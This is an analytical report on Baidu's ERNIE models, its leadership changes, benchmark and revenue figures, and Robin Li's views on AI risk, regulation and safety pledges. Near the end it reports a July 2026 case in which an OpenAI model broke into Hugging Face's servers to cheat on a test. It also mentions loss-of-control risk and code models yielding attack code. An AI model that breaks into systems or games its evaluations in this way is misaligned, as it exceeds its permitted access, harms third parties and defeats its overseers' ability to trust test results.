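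EqualOcean describes this as Li taking back control. It claims he was dissatisfied with Wang because Baidu had spent heavily and hired people but earned too little revenue from it. Its evidence is thin. An unnamed person close to Baidu told the outlet that the company cared too much about technology and was too slow to sell it, but that doesn't show what Li thought of Wang. Baidu had launched ERNIE 5.0 twelve days earlier, to good early ratings, so the split doesn't look like a punishment for a failed model.

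Leiphone's *百度基础模型换将，这一次把牌交给年轻人* (2026) gives almost the opposite diagnosis, that ERNIE's updates slowed and its language ability fell behind. An insider told Leiphone that data was an important reason. Baidu had considered material from its search engine and publishing platform an asset for training, but it could become a burden as the team aimed for higher scores.

One outlet thinks Baidu put too much into technology, and the other thinks the technology wasn't good enough. Both could be partly right if much of the research never improved ERNIE. But the two explanations call for different remedies, and if the main problem was selling, it is odd to blame Wang. Li had been saying since 2023 that applications mattered most, and he ran the company that was supposed to build them.

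In May 2026 Baidu set up the Model Committee above the two departments. The committee also reports to Li, and Baidu described its members as young researchers with a deep understanding of large models. Leiphone reports that Baidu was still looking outside the company for someone to turn ERNIE around, and had talked to Lin Junyang, known for his work on Alibaba's Qwen models. In July it appointed Sun Tianxiang, aged 29, as head of the Foundation Model Department and a member of the committee. *97年的孙天祥加入百度，任基础模型研发部负责人* (赵, 2026) reports that Sun has a doctorate from Fudan University, had published more than 40 papers at major AI conferences and had founded a start-up. Leiphone sees his age as an advantage because he learned the field by working on open models and agents, while Baidu's older leaders came from search and language processing. As far as his published record shows, he had not run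 a model team in a company of Baidu's size.

Accounts differ on when Wu Tian stepped aside. National Business Daily's *百度集团副总裁吴甜，已离职* (2026) puts it in May, while EqualOcean says Sun replaced Wu in July. If the newspaper is right, the department may have gone about two months without a permanent head. Baidu confirmed on 29 October that Wu had left the company. A change of leader within eight months is the kind of instability critics complain about, but a company that had decided its first choice wasn't working would also make such a change.

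Li has conceded part of the critics' case. At Baidu World in November 2026, he told Yang Yuanqing, the chief executive of Lenovo, that Baidu had at first let each department train its own models, which was inefficient. Baidu later gave the job to a dedicated team, which wasted less effort, according to Yicai's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑* (2026). Yicai doesn't date the change, so Li may have been describing 2025 or an earlier period. In either case, he had allowed the same kind of duplication within Baidu that he called a waste for China in 2023.

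### ERNIE 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5 in tests

The preview of ERNIE 5.0 tied for second place worldwide on text on LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It ranked first among Chinese models. Baidu released the full version, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, in January 2026 and said it beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 High across more than 40 benchmarks.

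Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests, was less impressed. It gave the reasoning version of the preview 29.1 on its overall index, according to a copy of the scores from March 2026 in Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*. Design for Online's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* lists it as 105th of 365 models in May. By then it was competing with models up to half a year newer, so the rank understates how well it compared at launch.

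The separate scores are more informative. The preview scored 85% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, but 25% on hard command-line tasks and 6.7% on questions about long documents (so low that a technical fault is possible). A model with these scores can please people in a short chat and still be poor at the long practical jobs that companies want agents to do. Artificial Analysis' *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Previewの知能、性能、料金の分析* gives no score on the current version of the index because the preview has no public API through which outsiders could test it.

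ERNIE 5.1 followed in May 2026 and is the hardest of the three to judge, because the November reviews of ERNIE 5.5 mostly compare the newer model with rivals rather than with 5.1. TMTPost's *实测百度文心5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) credits the new model with twice the output efficiency of its predecessor, but that measures speed, not the quality of the answers.

More evidence is available for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, which is much smaller than 5.0. In a comparison on eight benchmarks, mostly of coding, office work and other agent tasks, it came first on two and second on four. Leiphone points out that some of the scores were reported by the models' own makers. The CodeArena ranking is better evidence because Baidu doesn't run it. The model scored 1668 there, behind much larger Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. That is a good result for a cheap, fast model, but Baidu hasn't yet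 shown that it can match the leaders with a large one.

Journalists who tried it were mostly pleased. Leiphone asked for a comic rhythm game in which a crowd of characters reacts to the player's success or failure, and got a working version after several rounds and about seven and a half minutes. TMTPost got an interactive personality quiz in 137 seconds and liked the design. It also asked for a simple 3D board game, and found that different models handle such tasks about equally well. These few trials around launch day can't show how reliable the model is in daily use.

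Some of the work behind the improvement probably began before Sun joined Baidu. He presented the model on stage, but he had been at the company for only about four months when Flash Base came out. Baidu had trained it from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens, and designing such a model, collecting the data and running the training takes a long time. The credit for ERNIE 5.0 is also shared, because it reached its full release under Wu Tian's department after Wang's organisation had built the preview.

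### Has the strategy paid?

Baidu's accounts are the best evidence for defenders of its leaders' decisions. In the first half of 2026, AI brought in 26.1 billion yuan, or 51% of revenue from what Baidu calls its general business, and that share rose to 53% in the third quarter.

| Billion yuan | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Third quarter, change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
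| General business | 51.2 | 25.0 | +1% |
| All AI | 26.1 | 13.2 | +37% |
| Cloud infrastructure | 16.1 | 8.2 | +94% |
| AI applications | 5.0 | 2.6 | about flat |
| AI marketing | 4.9 | 2.4 | −15% |

More than 60% of Baidu's AI revenue comes from cloud infrastructure, which largely means renting out computing power. In the third quarter, infrastructure revenue grew by about 4 billion yuan from a year earlier, while total AI revenue grew by only 3.6 billion, so revenue from the rest of the AI business fell. The calculation comes from *AI业务收入占比又过半，百度押注智能组织的深层逻辑* (2026), a sponsored article on Caixin's site that otherwise promotes Baidu's strategy.

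The cloud figures support Li's decision to invest in chips and data centres, but they provide very little evidence about ERNIE, because customers who rent Baidu's chips can train or run any model on them. Sales of tokens to outside customers on Qianfan are more relevant. They rose by 1,159%, but the results coverage doesn't give the starting amount, and Qianfan also carries other companies' models.

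The flat line for applications is the awkward one for Li, because Baidu's growth has come from selling the machines underneath them.

Advertising revenue fell by 22%, from 15.3 billion yuan to 11.9 billion. Baidu attributed the fall in AI marketing, which seems to be part of that total, partly to competition and partly to its own decision to make AI search pleasant to use before making money from it, according to 中国商报. This explanation makes sense, because people who get a full answer at the top of the page have less reason to click on an advertisement. So some of the lost income probably resulted from the strategy that the defenders praise.

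Baidu had 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments at the end of September and hoped to announce its first dividend by the end of the year, according to 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). ByteDance may be able to outspend it year after year on chips and researchers. But Baidu could have matched the 6 billion yuan that the whole industry spent competing for users with about 2% of its reserves, so it could afford to compete and chose not to.

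The profit figures are mixed. Dow Jones' *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026) reported net profit of 1.395 billion yuan, below the 1.65 billion the market expected, but adjusted operating profit was slightly above forecasts. Henry He, the chief financial officer, predicted in September that profit margins on AI could soon approach those of search, and that new clusters of AI chips could pay for themselves in two to three years, according to TechNode's *Baidu CFO says AI could soon match search business in profit* (2026). If he is right, Baidu's AI spending will look much better by 2029. Li has been less consistent. In the conversation with Yang on 12 November, he agreed that it was too early to discuss the return on AI spending, but five days later, at the APEC summit, he was asking for a return.

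Even much better results wouldn't settle why ERNIE lost its lead. Nobody can know how it would have done since 2023 with a free chatbot or with Wang still in charge of the models. Baidu changed its prices, its managers and its policy on open models while its rivals were also improving, so the effects can't be separated in any of the figures above. The departures could even be a result of ERNIE's decline rather than a cause.

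Other Chinese companies are the nearest thing to a control group. DeepSeek worked under the same chip rules and had no search engine to launch from, yet its app had 130 million monthly users in June 2026. That counts against the idea that chip controls or a lack of existing users doomed ERNIE. But DeepSeek had no advertising business to protect, so Alibaba, an older company with a lot to lose, is a fairer comparison. Alibaba also replaced its main AI app, Quark, with Qwen, and Qwen still reached 167 million monthly users. Renaming and reshuffling products clearly isn't fatal, so critics need a better explanation for how ERNIE lost its lead.

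## What Baidu's leaders say about AI risk and regulation

When Robin Li talks about AI risk, he mostly means lost jobs, leaked data, road deaths and regulation that comes too early. His reported remarks contain little about the dangers that many American labs plan for, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developers' control. Baidu has signed China's main industry pledge on AI safety, but the pledge doesn't require a company to decide in advance when it would hold a model back.

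### General intelligence, jobs and energy

Li set out his views most fully in a TIME interview, Campbell's *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (2026). Li and Campbell spoke at the Baidu World conference in November 2025, and TIME published the interview on 25 January 2026.

"I don't think about AGI a lot," Li said. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. Li set a much higher standard, describing it as a single model that is "better than anyone at every aspect", and said he wasn't convinced that such a thing exists. It is unclear from his answer whether he expects a weaker form, such as a model that does most office work as well as an ordinary professional, which would still be very disruptive.

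Li added that even an Einstein can't solve a problem he doesn't know exists. This is a good reason to build AI close to factories and customers, but not a reason to think general intelligence is impossible, since somebody could tell the system about the problem. At VivaTech in Paris in May 2024, according to news reports, Li said AGI was more than ten years away. He seems to have moved from estimating when AGI will arrive to doubting the idea, though he may only have changed his definition of it.

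Li told Campbell that mainstream Americans treat AGI as a Manhattan Project, with huge state investment meant to put their country ahead, while China wants AI that makes goods cheaply and efficiently. His claim about state money is doubtful. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes Stargate, the big American data-centre project that President Trump announced, as a private venture, and mentions an $8.2 billion Chinese government AI fund.

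Wang Haifeng has sounded more enthusiastic about general intelligence than Li. While promoting ERNIE around the time of version 3.5, he listed four basic abilities (understanding, generation, logic and memory) and said that large language models had all four and so brought the dawn of general AI, according to the news site 环球网. When Baidu Research put ethics on its list of technology trends for 2023, Wang's comment in Tsinghua University's *Baidu Research Unveils Top 10 Tech Trends for 2023* was about AI becoming easier to use and more effective. Neither remark deals with safety, and it is also unclear what Sun Tianxiang, who now directs the main ERNIE models, thinks about it. This account therefore lacks the views of the people closest to the models, but that doesn't show that either man is unconcerned.

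Li has changed his mind about AI's effect on jobs. In May 2023 he told the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin that he was "not worried" that large models would reduce job opportunities, according to Pandaily's *Baidu’s Robin Li Says AI Cannot Replace Humans*. By the TIME interview he expected "downward pressure for employment" in the near term, with more jobs only in the longer run. His example of new work was data labelling. Baidu has helped cities set up labelling centres that employ thousands of people, a small number for a country of China's size.

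On 12 November 2026, in his speech on the "intelligent organization", Li said that jobs would converge on two kinds rather than disappear: "Builders", who create new things, and "Sellers", who deal with other people and win their trust. He made a similar point to Lenovo's Yang Yuanqing at the same conference, saying that emotional ties between people still matter, Yicai reported.

He gave no date for this and no estimate of how many people either job would employ. Baidu's own products fit the theory poorly. The company runs robotaxis, and a taxi driver is neither a Builder nor much of a Seller. Xinhua also reported that Dazi, Baidu's office assistant, does both building and selling work, generating 90% of its own team's code and half of its publicity material.

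Li said the most obvious way to save energy was to make models smaller and cheaper to run. He claimed that Chinese models could run at a tenth or even a hundredth of the cost of American ones, because Chinese companies have less money and more competition, and that lower energy use was a side effect. His argument holds for each answer, but total consumption also depends on how many answers people ask for, and Baidu's token sales have grown fast enough to cancel a tenfold saving.

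### From "safe and controllable" to half a step behind

In January 2018 China Daily quoted a "Li", presumably Robin Li, as saying that people were able to make the world safe, in reply to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI threatened humanity. That March, at the China Development Forum in Beijing, he complained that the public ignored 500 road deaths a day while the whole world worried about one Uber accident. According to Pandaily's *Baidu CEO*, he also said that Chinese consumers would often trade some personal data for convenience if companies protected their privacy.

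Li repeated his argument about road safety at the APEC summit on 17 November 2026. He said that more than a million people die in traffic each year and that robotaxis' safety record was about ten times as good as human drivers', according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). Baidu's cars had driven more than 390 million kilometres by the end of October. The article doesn't explain how the comparison was made, and the result depends heavily on which roads and crashes are counted. Fatal crashes are also rare enough that deaths alone may not prove a tenfold difference over that distance.

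Li's four principles of AI ethics, usually dated to 2018, rank safety and controllability highest. The others include more equal access to technology and helping people to learn and grow, according to Hermes Investment, which had discussed Baidu's AI work with the company and drew on Baidu's 2020 social and environmental report. In its 2022 report, Baidu said it had contributed to nearly 100 standards on AI safety and ethics, according to finanzen.at.

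Li was also a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national body that advises the government. Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019) reported that in a speech there on 10 March 2019, he asked the government to lead planning and research on AI ethics. He warned that misuse of personal data could expose people's private lives, and wanted leading companies to take more responsibility for putting ethical principles into practice. According to Technology Times (2019), he also wanted more exchanges with other countries to reach a consensus.

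Li spoke about risk in his Tianjin speech of 18 May 2023, two months after prominent figures in the United States called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said that humanity's greatest danger was stagnation and a lack of invention, not the uncertainty that innovation brings, according to *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC* (Ma, 2023). Less than six weeks later, in Qufu, he called for comprehensive laws and ethical standards and said that developers should make risk prevention a priority (China Daily, 2023). The two speeches are compatible because he wanted a system of prevention that allows experiments and corrects mistakes.

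By the TIME interview he was warning against rules made in advance. He still wanted guardrails, but said regulators should stay about half a step behind the technology because they could hardly understand it better than its developers. In 2019 he had wanted the government to lead, but he was talking then about ethical norms more than binding rules, so this is a change of emphasis rather than a reversal.

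Li also told Campbell that China is stricter than America in one respect. A company may run a self-driving car in America unless a rule forbids it, but in China it needs a rule that allows it. Baidu has an interest in getting those permissions quickly.

### What Baidu has signed

In October 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and civil society organisations that works on responsible AI development (Partnership on AI, 2018). Ya-Qin Zhang, then Baidu's president, said that safety shouldn't be "an afterthought".

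Baidu had left the partnership by June 2020. The partnership's director said that the company blamed a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021 (reprinted by Slashdot, 2020). It is unclear whether it did. Corporate members paid an estimated low to middle six figures a year, according to Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020). Even $500,000 would have been about 0.003% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. Worsening relations between the US and China look like at least part of the explanation, though companies do cut small memberships in a bad year.

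Baidu wasn't among the 16 companies that signed safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the British government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), those companies promised that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks. Singer writes that Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign, although the organisers had approached others.

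That December, Baidu and 16 other companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to appoint someone responsible for safety, to have experts look for weaknesses by attacking each model before release, to protect data and to tell the public about a model's limits. They also promised to set "realistic safety risk baselines", but each company chooses its own, and the text doesn't require it to stop if a model crosses one.

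A successor released in July 2025 added a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, and another on international cooperation. The 2024 version asked companies to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, but that wording is missing from the text in IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The article lists no signatories, so it doesn't show whether Baidu signed again.

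Many Western companies have gone further in writing, with what they call frontier safety frameworks. Under these, a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. If the result passes a threshold chosen beforehand, the developer must add protections or withhold the model. At least 12 companies had published or announced such a framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Neither Chinese pledge requires such thresholds, and it is unclear whether Baidu has published any.

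### Present harms and severe ones

There is a good case for Li's focus on privacy, reliability and jobs, because it addresses harms that people already suffer and much of what his regulators check. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative model that could sway opinion have had to register it and pass a security assessment before release. They must show that it upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights. A 2025 standard lists 31 categories of risk to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) concludes that these rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

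Baidu also trails the leading labs, so a rival's model would probably become dangerous first and give Baidu some warning. The Western safety frameworks may also be worth less than they appear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria, and the scores were low. The promises were often too vague to predict what a company would do or to check whether it had kept them.

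Staying half a step behind only works for mistakes that someone can undo, such as a faulty robotaxi, which Baidu can take off the road. Anyone may already have copied the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, and can retrain them later with better methods. If a rival's model then exposed a danger, Baidu couldn't recall those copies.

Building models for practical uses doesn't remove the problem either, because a model that learns to write good code also learns skills that help an attacker. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, examined 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk. It was concerned partly by how often amateurs could get complete attack code, Zhang and colleagues report. Loss of control also looks less remote than it did when Li spoke to TIME. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke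 into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to cheat on a test, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026).

Li can't easily dismiss these as American worries. China's official but nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework names weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model policy that Chinese companies could adopt, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that can halt a release. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such policies compulsory. A company that releases open weights has considerably more reason to adopt thresholds than to wait.

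### Conviction or compliance

Baidu's signature on the Chinese pledge is weak evidence of what Li believes. The alliance behind the pledge takes guidance from the industry ministry, and Singer notes that Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely. A company would have signed even if it only wanted to stay on good terms with the ministry.

The timing of Li's statements is more useful evidence. He was calling for ethical norms in 2019, four years before the rules on generative AI, which suggests some real interest. His call for laws in June 2023 is weaker evidence because it came less than two months before those rules took effect. His preference for applications also looks like his own, because he was arguing for it in 2023, while the government's "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy dates from August 2025, according to the China Academy of Information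 and Communications Technology. But the preference also suits Baidu's business, and the timing can't show whether it reflects Li's beliefs or the company's commercial interest.

The best evidence would be a step that cost Baidu money and that no regulator had required, such as delaying a profitable model because it failed a safety test. Outsiders may not see all the evidence, because a company can do safety work without disclosing it. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but hasn't published the results. Baidu could settle much of the question at its next open release by publishing the results of such tests before it releases the weights, along with the score that would have led it to keep the model closed.
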